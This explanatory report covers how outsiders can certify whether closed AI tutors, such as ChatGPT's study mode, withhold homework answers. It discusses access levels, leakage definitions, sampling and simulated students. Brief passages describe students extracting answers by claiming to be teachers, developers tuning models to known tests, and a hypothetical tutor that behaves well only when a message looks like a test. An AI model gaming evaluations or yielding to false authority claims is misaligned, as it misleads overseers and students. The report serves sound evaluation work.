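# Verifying consistent behaviour in black-box AI systems: what can and cannot be certified without access to model internals

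## Closed models, consistency and certificates

Black-box verification is the attempt to establish how an AI model behaves from its inputs and outputs alone. It is needed because the companies behind the most widely used language models keep them closed. The models run on company servers, and customers reach them through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages and collect replies. Customers never see the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Yet schools, regulators and researchers often have to vouch for such a model or decide whether to trust someone else's assurances about it.

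Suppose a school is considering a closed AI tutor for mathematics homework, and the head of department wants to know whether it withholds the answer until the student has made an attempt. This is a question about a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it is harder to settle than a question of fact. Anyone can check that 2/3 + 3/4 is 17/12, but a checker has to read the whole conversation to judge whether the tutor should have written "17/12". After an honest attempt, that line confirms the student's work, but in reply to the student's opening message it is answer leakage, the disclosure of an answer or decisive step that the student should have worked out.

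### What an outsider can reach

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort the kinds of access an auditor may have. Applied to the tutor, they come out like this:

| Access | What the tester gets | What the school could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Play a student and read the replies |
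| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | See how close a hint came to being an answer |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with the power to alter them | Look inside the model for whatever governs withholding |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Read the company's instructions to the tutor and its own leak counts |

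White-box access gives a tester the model's weights, while outside-the-box access gives information about the model's development, such as documents on the company's training data and internal tests. A tester could have either without the other, and could even have a full set of documents without ever using the model.

With black-box access, the school tests a commercial tutor as a whole, including the model, its hidden instructions, and any memory of earlier chats or filters on inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study such filters separately. This is acceptable for the school up to a point, since students also use the whole product. It becomes a problem when the company changes one component and nobody outside knows which component produced the behaviour the school tested. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access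 is too little for a rigorous audit, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum every auditor should have.

### The commercial learning modes

Students already have products that promise the behaviour the school wants. In July 2025 OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT, a setting that offers guiding questions and hints instead of quick answers. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025), the setting ran on custom system instructions, text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to steer the model. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

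Eight months later, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) again describes study mode as running on custom system instructions. As of November 2026, the company's help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, does not explain how study mode is built, but it keeps a milder form of the concession. It says that study mode "may sometimes provide a direct answer" and suggests that the student ask for hints instead. A student who wanted the answer has little reason to ask for hints. Neither the help page nor OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about teenagers mentions the training planned in 2025, so an outsider cannot tell whether it has happened.

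According to that August announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT for Teens can recognise when a student seems to be taking a shortcut through an assignment and redirect them to study mode, and parents can schedule hours when study mode is on by default. Administrators of some school and university workspaces can require it. However, the help page says that neither the parents' schedule nor the administrators' requirement applies in Projects, which are separate areas of ChatGPT, or in GPTs, which are customised versions of it. If nobody has locked the setting, a student on a desktop computer can remove it with the Backspace key. A school that asks about "the tutor" therefore has to specify which configuration it means.

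OpenAI tested study mode's effect on learning in a randomised study of more than 300 college students. Students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than a control group without AI; in neuroscience the difference was too small to tell from chance. These results don't show whether study mode leaks answers, because a tutor could raise marks while leaking them, or withhold them without teaching anything.

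There is little evidence on the behaviour itself. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) tried OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's Learning Mode by hand, "dozens of times", on topics from quadratic equations to Latin to black holes. They found that all three spent almost no time on what the student already knew and were wordy, more so as a conversation went on. OpenAI's mode still gave away answers "with minimal prompting". Google's and Anthropic's tended to rephrase the problem when a student was confused, with little effort to find the cause.

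The three acknowledge that their trials were informal, and they published no counts, so "with minimal prompting" could describe half the conversations or only three. Perczel and Chow also run Polygence, a tutoring company whose data trained TeachLM, a competing tutor, and the paper's case for TeachLM rests on the claim that instructions alone cannot make a good tutor. The models they tried are more than a year old, so the findings are dated, but the obstacle to more rigorous testing remains. None of the three modes was available through an API, which made large, repeatable tests difficult, and OpenAI's help page still lists study mode only for the web and phones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists easy repeated querying among the merits of black-box audits. That is true of a bare model behind an API, but to test the product that students use, someone may have to type the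 prompts by hand.

### Why replies vary, and four senses of consistency

A chatbot will usually give different replies to the same message sent twice. A language model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next draw, so an early draw can shape everything that follows. Suppose a student writes "just tell me", and the model gives a 90% chance to "What", which opens a guiding question, and 10% to "The", which opens "The answer is". About one in ten students who send that message will get the answer. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a fixed input produces it under repeated sampling. In this example, the elicitation probability of giving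 the answer is 10%.

"Consistent" can mean that a model behaves the same way across repeats of one input, across rewordings, across different people and situations, or across different dates. A model can be consistent in any of these senses without being consistent in the others.

*Nobody Asked How I Got 5/7* (Kim, 2026) reports a mathematics teacher's small trial of repeated runs with ordinary ChatGPT and ordinary Gemini. Kim pasted in a paragraph asking for one question at a time on 2/3 + 3/4, with no answer and no steps, then offered a classic wrong answer, 5/7, which comes from adding the numerators and adding the denominators. Kim ran the test twice with each tool, in fresh chats. ChatGPT replied both times with a single question and no rule. Gemini's first reply named the error and stated that the denominators must match. Its second, a minute later, left out the rule, hinted that 5/7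 was too small to be the sum, and asked the student two questions.

Whether Gemini was inconsistent depends on the behaviour being tested. Its two runs agree on withholding the final answer, since neither reply, as Kim reports them, contains 17/12, but they differ on withholding the steps. ChatGPT's two clean runs are weak evidence of consistency, because a tutor with a 10% chance of leaking on each run would pass both 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

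An AI tutor can respond consistently to a repeated message and still fail when the message is reworded. For example, a tutor with its randomness turned off might give a hint whenever a student writes "Can you help me with question 4?" but give the answer whenever a student writes "What do I put for question 4?" Repeating either message a hundred times would show no variation, and a tester who tried only the first wording would report that the tutor never gives away answers.

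An AI system that behaves consistently in one subject may not do so in another. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher tested study mode by deliberately writing 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, where the exponent should be −5. Study mode caught the error and explained step by step how to correct it. With an argument essay, it first said it would not write the paper, but when the teacher later submitted a rough opening paragraph, it supplied a polished rewrite as an "example". This is one person's experience. An essay also has no single answer to withhold, so it is harder to distinguish helping a student from doing the work for them. Still, a school that tested only mathematics would have missed this behaviour.

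ChatGPT may behave differently for different users as well as different subjects, and a tester may not notice. If memory is on, ChatGPT may use a student's past chats to personalise study mode, so two students who type the same sentence may not be sending the model the same input. OpenAI also moves users into ChatGPT for Teens when it estimates that they are under 18, so a teacher testing from an adult account may be testing a different product from the one a fourteen-year-old uses.

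A tutor could also pass every test on Monday and fail on Tuesday, because the company can replace the model or edit the instructions without changing the button. Study mode works with every ChatGPT model, so the model behind it changes as OpenAI releases new ones. In *Restore "Study and Learn" mode for Pro / Plus users*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber complained that the button itself had disappeared from the menu; the help page now lists it for all plans. Kim therefore gave exact dates for the fractions trial, 27 and 28 September 2026.

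### What a certificate states

Since "the tutor is consistent" can mean so many things, an outsider who wants to vouch for it needs a narrower form of words. A certificate, in the sense used from here on, is a dated statement that a named behaviour occurs at no more (or no less) than a stated rate, over a stated population of inputs, with a stated confidence. For the school it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

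> As of 5 December 2026, when Year 8 students at this school use the tutor in study mode for algebra homework, it gives the answer before the student has attempted the problem in at most 3% of conversations (95% confidence).

The behaviour is giving the answer before the student has attempted the problem. The input population is Year 8 algebra conversations, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and the rate is meaningful only for that population. Suppose the tutor gives the answer early in 1% of algebra conversations and 30% of essay conversations. The overall rate is 3.9% if nine conversations in ten are algebra, but 15.5% if half are, even though the tutor hasn't changed.

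The certified rate is an upper limit, and a limit of 3% still allows failures. If 200 students each hold five conversations a week, they could see 30 leaks a week without making the certificate false. The 95% confidence applies to the testing method rather than to the tutor. A tester who repeatedly used the method on fresh samples would make a true statement at least 95 times in 100.

*Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, uses the same core idea, which it calls a probabilistic specification. One example requires that a response to a prompt from a harm-eliciting distribution be safe with probability at least 0.99. The tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the desirable responses, and uses the count to compute a range for the true probability. A certificate for a closed product also needs a date, which matters less for a model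 file that the tester can keep on disk.

A benchmark score looks like a certificate but supports a weaker claim. If a tutor withholds the answer on 97 of 100 published test problems, its 97% score describes only those problems and doesn't show how often students meet similar ones. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If the tester had instead drawn 100 conversations at random from the school's own population, the same result would support a certificate. The certified upper limit on the failure rate would be about 8%, rather than the observed 3%, because a sample of 100 could contain unusually few failures by chance.

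A proof about every input would be a far stronger claim, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token messages, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Proofs about a single input are possible with access to the probabilities of the model's replies. *BEAVER* (2025) is a verifier that computes bounds on how a model will respond to one prompt by adding up the probabilities of possible replies instead of sampling them. For example, if it has found replies that leak the answer with a total probability of 12%, and replies that don't with a total of 80%, the remaining 8% is unchecked. The chance of a leak is therefore between 12% and 20%, with no sampling error.

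To cover many prompts, even *BEAVER* relies on a sample. In one test it used 300 prompts designed to extract private data, and counted a prompt as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of printing an address from the leaked Enron files. For each of five models, at least 42% of prompts of this kind were risky, at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% lowered these minimums by a point or two. The school sees only the replies in a chat window, not their probabilities, so it has to sample both the students' messages and the tutor's replies.

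## Stating a teaching disposition as a testable claim

A certificate has to describe a behaviour precisely enough that two people who read the same conversation will agree on whether it occurred. Readers can check "7 × 8 = 56" against an answer key, but they have no such key for "the tutor teaches by guiding".

A teaching disposition is hard to state as a testable claim, partly because the claim covers how the tutor would treat future students as well as how it has treated past ones. The right act also depends on what the student knows. "What happens if you take 2x from both sides?" helps a student who is stuck halfway through an equation but confuses one who hasn't started algebra. Often several acts are right. When a student writes a wrong line of algebra, a good tutor might ask how they got it, point to the faulty term or suggest checking the result. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024),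 in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, note that this makes automatic measures that compare a reply with a reference reply unreliable, and that even a reply like "Hello" can inflate the scores. The behaviour may also be visible only across several turns. A tutor that gives one line of the solution in each of three replies has solved the problem, although each reply looks like a hint on its own.

A model can know the facts but teach poorly. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) graded 11 language models, most of them small, as tutors for middle-school students programming a virtual robot. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, earned 76% of the available points for accuracy but only 6% for giving a hint instead of the solution, despite instructions not to give answers away. The hint score is based on only eight questions, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

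### Masks, finks and mimics

Philosophers have argued for decades about what a disposition is, mostly using examples such as fragile glasses and live wires. Their puzzle cases are useful here because each corresponds to a way of misreading a tutor's replies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simple conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions came about. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. If this analysis were sufficient, testing a tutor would be straightforward. The tester would create the conditions, send the message and observe the response.

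A glass in thick packing is a counterexample because it would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, compares this to taking an antidote, which saves the person without changing the poison. A closed tutor may contain masks too. If a filter deletes final answers before they reach the student, a tester will see none, even if the model gives them out freely. The replies therefore support a claim about the product with its filter on, but not about the same model with the filter off.

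In other cases, the disposition vanishes when someone tests it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that monitors a live wire and makes it dead the instant a conductor touches it, so nobody could find out that the wire was live by touching it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) calls such dispositions finkish. A tutor's tendency to give answers would be finkish if it disappeared whenever a message looked like a test. Sending more messages that look like tests wouldn't expose the tendency, because each would set off the same change.

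The electro-fink can also make a dead wire live on contact, so that the test produces the property it was meant to detect. Kim's fractions trial has the same weakness as evidence about ordinary use, because Kim began by asking for guidance. The replies therefore don't show what ChatGPT or Gemini does for a student who types in only the problem.

A mimic produces the right result for the wrong reason. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck because a man who hates styrofoam would hear the sound and tear it apart. Similarly, a tutor that cannot solve a problem will never give away the correct answer. Human tutors can also look like good guides because they don't reveal answers. Maurya and colleagues had annotators grade replies by novice human tutors in 60 conversations. The novices avoided revealing the answer in 80% of replies, but only 12% of replies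 gave proper guidance and under 2% made the next step clear. Their replies tended to be short and vague, such as "this is a good try". A tester can check whether a tutor is unable to solve the problem by asking for the answer in a setting where telling is allowed. If the tutor then solves it, inability is a less likely explanation for why it withheld the answer earlier.

Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* argues that ordinary cases refute the simple analysis, without sorcerers or trick wires. A fragile glass with a 90% chance of breaking might survive a particular blow by luck, and a fragile glass with one strong spot might survive a blow that lands there. A tutor's replies likewise vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. One reply that withholds the answer therefore doesn't establish a tendency to withhold, and one that reveals it doesn't refute that tendency.

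Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by redescribing the packed glass. They hold that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, rather than simply when struck. Lewis objects that two glasses with the same internal structure must have the same dispositions, whatever surrounds them. The school can leave this dispute open, since its students will use the whole product, including any parts that act like the packing. But it should specify the surroundings in its claim, much as Hájek proposes adding the environment to the description of the stimulus. It can't rule out every possible interference. As Bird points out, nobody could list every antidote to every poison, and an outsider likewise couldn't list everything in a closed product that might change a reply.

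David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer an account that suits a tester better. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass can therefore survive some blows and still be fragile. However, there are infinitely many possible cases, and it is hard to say how much weight each should have. A certificate avoids this problem by specifying an input population, which fixes which cases count and how much. But a tutor could meet the stated rate and still lack the general tendency that the head of department had in mind.

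### What existing definitions count

The word "fragile" names neither the blow nor the break, and "guides students" is just as silent about what the student does and what the tutor does in response. Researchers who grade AI tutors have had to fill in both. Maurya and colleagues combined several earlier schemes into eight dimensions, each a question about a single reply to a student who has made a mistake or is confused:

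| Dimension | Question about the reply | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does it recognise that there is a mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it point to where the mistake is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does it give a final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or an example? | Yes |
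| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the student has said so far? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural or robotic? | Natural |

Separating the dimensions exposes weaknesses in the novice tutors, who would look good if judged only on how often they revealed the answer. It also allows for odd combinations, such as "24 × 10 = ?", which tells the student what to do next without giving any guidance. Four annotators tried the scheme on eight conversations, agreed substantially and found no dimension missing or redundant. However, all four had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the study did not require teaching experience, so mathematics teachers might have wanted different dimensions.

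The taxonomy covers only replies to mistakes and confusion in mathematics, whereas the school is most worried about students who haven't started. Since annotators grade one reply at a time, they would miss an answer that the tutor gives away over several replies. Maurya and colleagues also don't specify how much each dimension matters, so two schools could reach opposite verdicts from the same eight scores.

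Researchers define answer leakage in several ways, the narrowest of which counts only the final answer. A grading prompt in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, counts a hint as a leak if it contains the correct answer or anything mathematically equivalent, and exempts methods and partial set-ups. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) includes a prompt that checks the *student's* message for the final number instead. This catches an answer however the tutor conveyed it, but on its own it can't distinguish a student who got the number from the tutor from one who worked it out. Narrow definitions are easy to apply consistently, but a tutor can satisfy them while doing all the reasoning for the student and leaving out only the final answer.

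*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) adapts the eight-dimension taxonomy and defines leakage more broadly, as revealing either the correct answer or key solution steps too early. This is closer to what teachers mean, but graders have to decide which steps are "key".

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, makes leakage depend on permission. A disclosure is a leak if the tutor was not authorised to make it at that moment, so the same sentence can be a leak in one conversation and good teaching in another. Kadir sets out five levels of permitted help:

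- asking for the student's next step of reasoning;
- breaking off a smaller goal while holding back the decisive calculation;
- stating a concept without applying it to the problem;
- naming a procedure and leaving the student to carry it out;
- giving a worked answer, which needs authorisation for that particular problem.

This allows for cases where telling is right. The software in Kadir's system records which level applies to each reply, but an outsider testing a closed tutor sees only the reply. So the tester has to supply a rule for when disclosure is allowed, and the rule can use only what appears in the conversation or the settings.

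Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, judge a tutor's reply by what the student could work out after reading it. They break a problem into steps and record which results and methods the tutor has already shown. A student can derive a step if the tutor has shown the method for that kind of step and the student has all the inputs. A reply discloses too much if it makes the final answer, or more than a set share of the remaining steps, derivable. The definition needs a problem with clear steps, which an essay doesn't have, and it can only estimate what a particular student could do with the information.

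Two replies show how much these definitions differ. Suppose the homework is 5x + 3 = 2x + 18, and the student writes that they don't know where to start. One tutor replies, "Take 2x from both sides to get 3x + 3 = 18, then take away 3 to get 3x = 15. What is x?" Another solves a similar equation instead, "For 7x + 2 = 4x + 14, take 4x from both sides to get 3x + 2 = 14, take away 2 to get 3x = 12, and divide by 3 to get x = 4. Now try yours."

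| Definition of a leak | First two steps done for the student | Worked twin |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer (Maurya and colleagues) | No; "x = 5" never appears | No |
| The answer or key steps (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | No, read literally, since no step of the homework appears |
| Unauthorised disclosure (Kadir) | Yes, unless a worked answer is authorised | No, if the platform allows parallel examples |
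| What the student can now derive (Muttineni and colleagues) | Yes, if the limit is half the steps, since the student now has two of the three | Yes, since the student has now seen how to do every step |

Many mathematics teachers would accept the worked twin and use one themselves. Muttineni and colleagues treat it as a leak because a student can ask for one as "practice" and then copy the method line by line. Testing can't settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about teaching. The school has to define a leak before it counts any. Otherwise, a tutor that always uses worked twins could score anywhere from no leaks to all leaks on the same transcripts.

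### Turning the school's wish into a specification

The head of department's wish was for a tutor that withholds the answer until the student has made an attempt. Here is one way to write it down:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | A Year 8 student, on a school account with study mode locked on, asks for help with a set algebra problem and has shown no attempt at it. An attempt is a line of working, or a proposed answer with a reason. |
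| Permitted acts | Asking what the student has tried or would do next; pointing to part of the problem; stating a rule without applying it; naming a procedure and leaving the student to carry it out. |
| Forbidden acts | Giving the solution in any form; carrying out any step of it; working through the same problem with different numbers. |
| Exceptions | The student asks what a word or symbol means. The student has responded to two hints and is still stuck, in which case the tutor may show one step, but not the last. |
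| Unit of counting | One conversation of up to ten tutor replies. It fails if the tutor commits a forbidden act before the student's first attempt. |
| Tolerated rate | At most 3% of the conversations that meet the condition. |

The condition has to define an attempt, because otherwise a student could get the answer by typing "is it 4?" It also limits the evidence to what appears in the conversation. A human tutor might know that the student solved ten similar equations last week, but a grader reading the transcript would not, and couldn't fairly mark the reply on that basis.

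Several replies may be right, so the grader only has to decide whether a reply stayed within the list of permitted acts, which is partly based on Kadir's levels, and not which hint was best. The list of forbidden acts uses "any step" instead of the usual "decisive step" because an equation like this one has only three steps, and two graders will agree more readily on whether the tutor carried one out than on whether it was decisive. For longer problems, the school might have to go back to "decisive" and give examples. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops to refine their grading rules before they measured how well three annotators agreed, so the school should expect its first wording to fail on some real conversations.

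A tutor could satisfy every prohibition by replying "Keep trying!" ten times. The school should therefore also count the conversations in which the tutor never does anything on the permitted list, and set a separate limit for those. A combined score would let a tutor offset leaks by being very helpful elsewhere, or offset being useless by never leaking.

The exceptions matter because a direct explanation sometimes teaches better than a hint. Lane and Kageler accounted for this in their scoring by giving credit for hints that stopped short of the solution on debugging questions, and for clear explanations on conceptual questions, such as what a programming block does. A student who asks what "coefficient" means should get a definition, but that reply would fail a specification without this exception.

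Exceptions also create loopholes. In Kadir's system, permission for a worked answer must come from a teacher's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy, never from the user's own claim. The school needs the same rule. When Muttineni and colleagues sent two small tutor models messages in which the user claimed to be a teacher who needed the answer key, or a student who had finished and wanted to check, the models gave the answer more than half the time. If some students have permission for worked answers, the school should test their accounts as a separate population.

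The measured leak rate can depend heavily on whether the unit is a reply or a whole conversation. Suppose a tutor leaks in 1% of its replies, independently of one another. The chance of at least one leak in a ten-reply conversation is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, yet a company could truthfully advertise the 1%. Counting whole conversations also catches a solution that the tutor gives out one line at a time. It misses a student who opens a new chat to ask for each line, which is why Muttineni and colleagues track each learner across sessions. The school would need long-running test accounts to do the same. It would be more practical to certify single conversations and state that the limit doesn't cover answers collected over several.

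The denominator must be defined just as carefully. The sample certificate given earlier covered all algebra conversations, including those where the student had attempted the problem before opening the chat. If only a third of conversations open without an attempt, a tutor could leak in 9% of those and still meet the 3% limit. The specification therefore counts only conversations that meet the condition.

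No statistical method can supply the 3% figure. It depends on how much harm the school thinks an early answer does and what it would give up to prevent one. No sample can establish a rate of zero, and strictness has drawbacks. In Kadir's test of 599 replies, a filter that removed every leak flagged by a majority of the graders also replaced 581 of the replies and made the tutor less helpful.

### Behaviour, tendency and learning

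A specification helps the school separate three claims that are easily confused. The transcripts prove the first, "The tutor withheld the answer in these 20 conversations." The second, "The tutor tends to withhold the answer," is the claim being certified, and it requires a sample drawn from a defined population. The third, "Students learn from the tutor," requires measuring what students can do without the tutor's help and comparing them with students who were taught another way.

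Research on AI tutors thins out well before that last claim. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support:

| Evidence | Studies that reach at least this level |
|---|---|
| Quality of a component or response | 88 |
| Quality of the teaching | 76 |
| Effect on a later task or on the interaction | 27 |
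| Measured learning by real students | 10 |
| Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 |

Adak and colleagues warn against treating these shares as failure rates, because many of the studies examined grading methods or simulated students and were not meant to measure learning. A fairer group is the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching policy, such as asking guiding questions. Ten of those, about one in six, measured learning. The ladder ranks studies by the kind of claim they make, not by how their test conversations were chosen, so a study can count among the 76 on teaching quality without showing how often the tutor would behave the same way with a school's own students.

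Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach under some conditions. Several controlled studies found gains, but these depended on how the tutor structured its help, whether students engaged with it, what the researchers compared it with and when they tested the students. In one study, a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley held students' interest better than reading did but had no significant short-term advantage in learning. In a five-month trial in high schools, students did better on an exam without AI help when software adapted the order of their practice problems than when the order was fixed. That result supports adapting the order of practice, but it is not evidence that the tutor guided students instead of telling them the answers.

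## Choosing the students and problems to test with

The school's specification defines what counts as a leak and which conversations go into the total. It doesn't specify how often each kind of conversation occurs, such as how many students start by pasting in the problem, give up after one hint, or keep asking for the answer. A tester who gets these proportions wrong may certify a rate that doesn't apply to the school, even if the rest of the test is correct.

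### What the input population has to fix

The leak rate can change with the subject. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested language models as tutors in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The models gave away answers especially often in chemistry, where one did so in 37.9% of its replies. A school that wants to use a tutor for both algebra and chemistry needs a certificate for each, or one certificate that states the share of test problems from each subject.

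Testers have to consider problem difficulty and student ability together, because 3x = 15 is trivial for one Year 8 student and baffling for another. A student who can almost solve the problem alone gives the tutor few occasions to leak the answer, so most tutors will look good if a tester pairs easy problems with able students.

Conversation length matters because each extra reply is another chance for the tutor to give away the solution. In a test from *SocraticRepair* (2026), a paper on tutoring for programmers, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed the solution too early in 7.4% of its replies and 33.3% of its conversations, which averaged five rounds. If each reply carried the same independent risk, about 54% of ten-round conversations would include a premature disclosure.

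Students also differ in how persistently they ask for answers. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a tutor for mathematical proof, also built on GPT-4o, that withheld the solution when a student pasted in a homework question but supplied it if the student kept asking. A tester who sent one message per problem might have found no leaks.

Finally, the population has to include the tutor's configuration. An outsider can't read the system prompt (the tutor's hidden instructions), so the school should record everything that might change it, such as the account type and settings. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that students could switch study mode on or off mid-conversation. Unless the school locks the setting, it has to decide whether a conversation that starts in study mode and finishes outside it counts. Students' backgrounds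 may matter too. Zhao and colleagues vary them deliberately, but doing so requires matched pairs of conversations.

For the school, the finished definition might look like this, with invented percentages:

| Feature | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problems | All algebra problems set for Year 8 this term, weighted by how many students receive each |
| Student ability | The spread of marks in the last algebra test, matched to the problems each group receives |
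| Opening message | 50% paste in the problem alone, 30% ask how to start, 20% ask for the answer |
| Manner afterwards | 80% follow the hints, 18% ask for the answer again, 2% press hard for it |
| Length | As in last term's conversations, up to ten tutor replies |
| Configuration | School account, study mode locked on, memory on, system prompt unknown |

### Logs, scripts and simulated students

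The best source for those percentages is a record of what real students do. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 9,000 chats from four tutoring benchmarks and five chatbots in real use. A language model scored how far each student followed the tutor's guidance, from −1 (ignored it and steered the chat) to +1 (followed it).

| Where the chats came from | Average uptake in each dataset |
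|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 0.59, 0.75, 0.76, 0.80 |
| Three deployed chatbots with instructions to guide | 0.30, 0.36, 0.68 |
| Two deployed chatbots without such instructions | −0.07, −0.02 |

The deployed chatbot that scored 0.68 ran on Khan Academy, and its dataset consists of chats selected to show effective use. Elsewhere, students often ignored the tutor's question and asked for what they wanted. Neagu and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer. But a tutor that withholds answers from the cooperative students in a benchmark may face much more pressure to give them once it is deployed.

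It is unclear how much more pressure Year 8 students would apply. All four benchmarks involve school-level work, while all four deployed chatbots with low uptake served university students, so some of the gap may be due to the students' ages. In three of the benchmarks, a language model played at least some of the students. In the fourth, real students worked with human tutors, whom they may find harder to ignore. The school would learn more from a few hundred of its own students' chats than from any of these averages.

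A tester can safely reuse only the student's opening message from a log, because later messages respond to the original tutor's replies, and a different tutor would have written something else. Another option is to give the tutor a recorded conversation and grade only its next reply. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) did this with four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. An automatic grader passed 85.5% to 90.5% of their replies on guidance but only 46.5% to 63.5% on making the next step clear. These are some of the more recent models in published tutoring tests, but a single reply can't show whether a tutor gives in when a student persists.

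Privacy also limits the use of logs. Neagu and colleagues used one university dataset under ethics approval and another under the institution's privacy policy. A school's logs come mostly from minors and may contain names or personal troubles, and pasting them into a commercial tutor discloses them again. The school can avoid much of this privacy risk by using the logs only to count how often each kind of message occurs, then writing new messages of each kind.

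The alternatives trade realism for convenience:

| Source | Cost | Realism | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real students | Low if the school already keeps them, otherwise months of collection | High for opening messages, poor for later ones | Permission, removal of names, care over where the text goes |
| People playing students | High for each conversation | Fairly good, although a role-player has no homework due | Consent |
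| Scripted messages | Very low | Poor after the first message or two, because the script ignores the replies | No student data |
| Simulated students | Low for each conversation | Varies widely | No student data if someone only prompts the model; the same burdens as logs if someone trains it on students' chats |

A simulated student is a language model that plays the student, so it can react to whatever the tutor writes. It is the only cheap source that can hold a whole conversation, which is why so much of the research uses it. Its value depends on how closely it behaves like a real student.

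### How far simulated students depart from real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They took about 1,900 chats from Eedi, a learning platform where human tutors help middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics questions. For each student message in the test chats, they gave a language model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They then compared the result with the student's actual message on seven measures: the type of message (an answer, a question, an acknowledgement and so on), whether the answer was right, whether any mistake was the same, what the message implied about the student's growing knowledge, its meaning, its wording, and how well the tutor's real next reply fitted it.

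Some of the simulators were large models given a prompt, mainly GPT-4.1, and others were much smaller Llama models trained on Eedi chats. GPT-4.1 with plain instructions produced the right type of message 50% of the time, and the best of the trained Llama models did so 68% of the time. GPT-4.1 wrote too many requests for information and too few of the short acknowledgements and off-topic remarks that real students make. Real messages averaged 4.1 words, while GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 even with a sample chat to copy, and the best trained model averaged only 2.3. When a tutor asked one student to enter an answer if they were happy with it, the student wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

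The prompted models were slightly better at matching whether the student was right or wrong, but mainly because they usually answered correctly, as most of the real students did. When a real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with plain instructions reproduced it only 2% of the time, and the trained models did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how that student behaved in the same chat, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% of the mistakes. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring mathematics checked 190 messages and largely confirmed the ranking of the methods.

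Nobody knows what a perfect score would be, since a real student might not write the same message twice. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores. The training data comes from students talking to human tutors. It is the same Eedi collection that scored 0.76 for uptake in the comparison by Neagu and colleagues, so a simulator that matched it perfectly would still imitate students who mostly cooperate.

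A model playing a student can't set aside the algebra it has learned, so its errors tend to be slips in expert reasoning rather than the stable misconceptions that students have. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. It proposes that builders of simulated students state what the student knows, where its errors come from and how its knowledge changes with teaching. For the school, one such statement might be: "This student can subtract a number from both sides, but adds unlike terms, so that 5x + 3 becomes 8x, and keeps doing so until the tutor addresses it." A tester can then check that the simulator makes this error on ten similar problems before using it to test the tutor.

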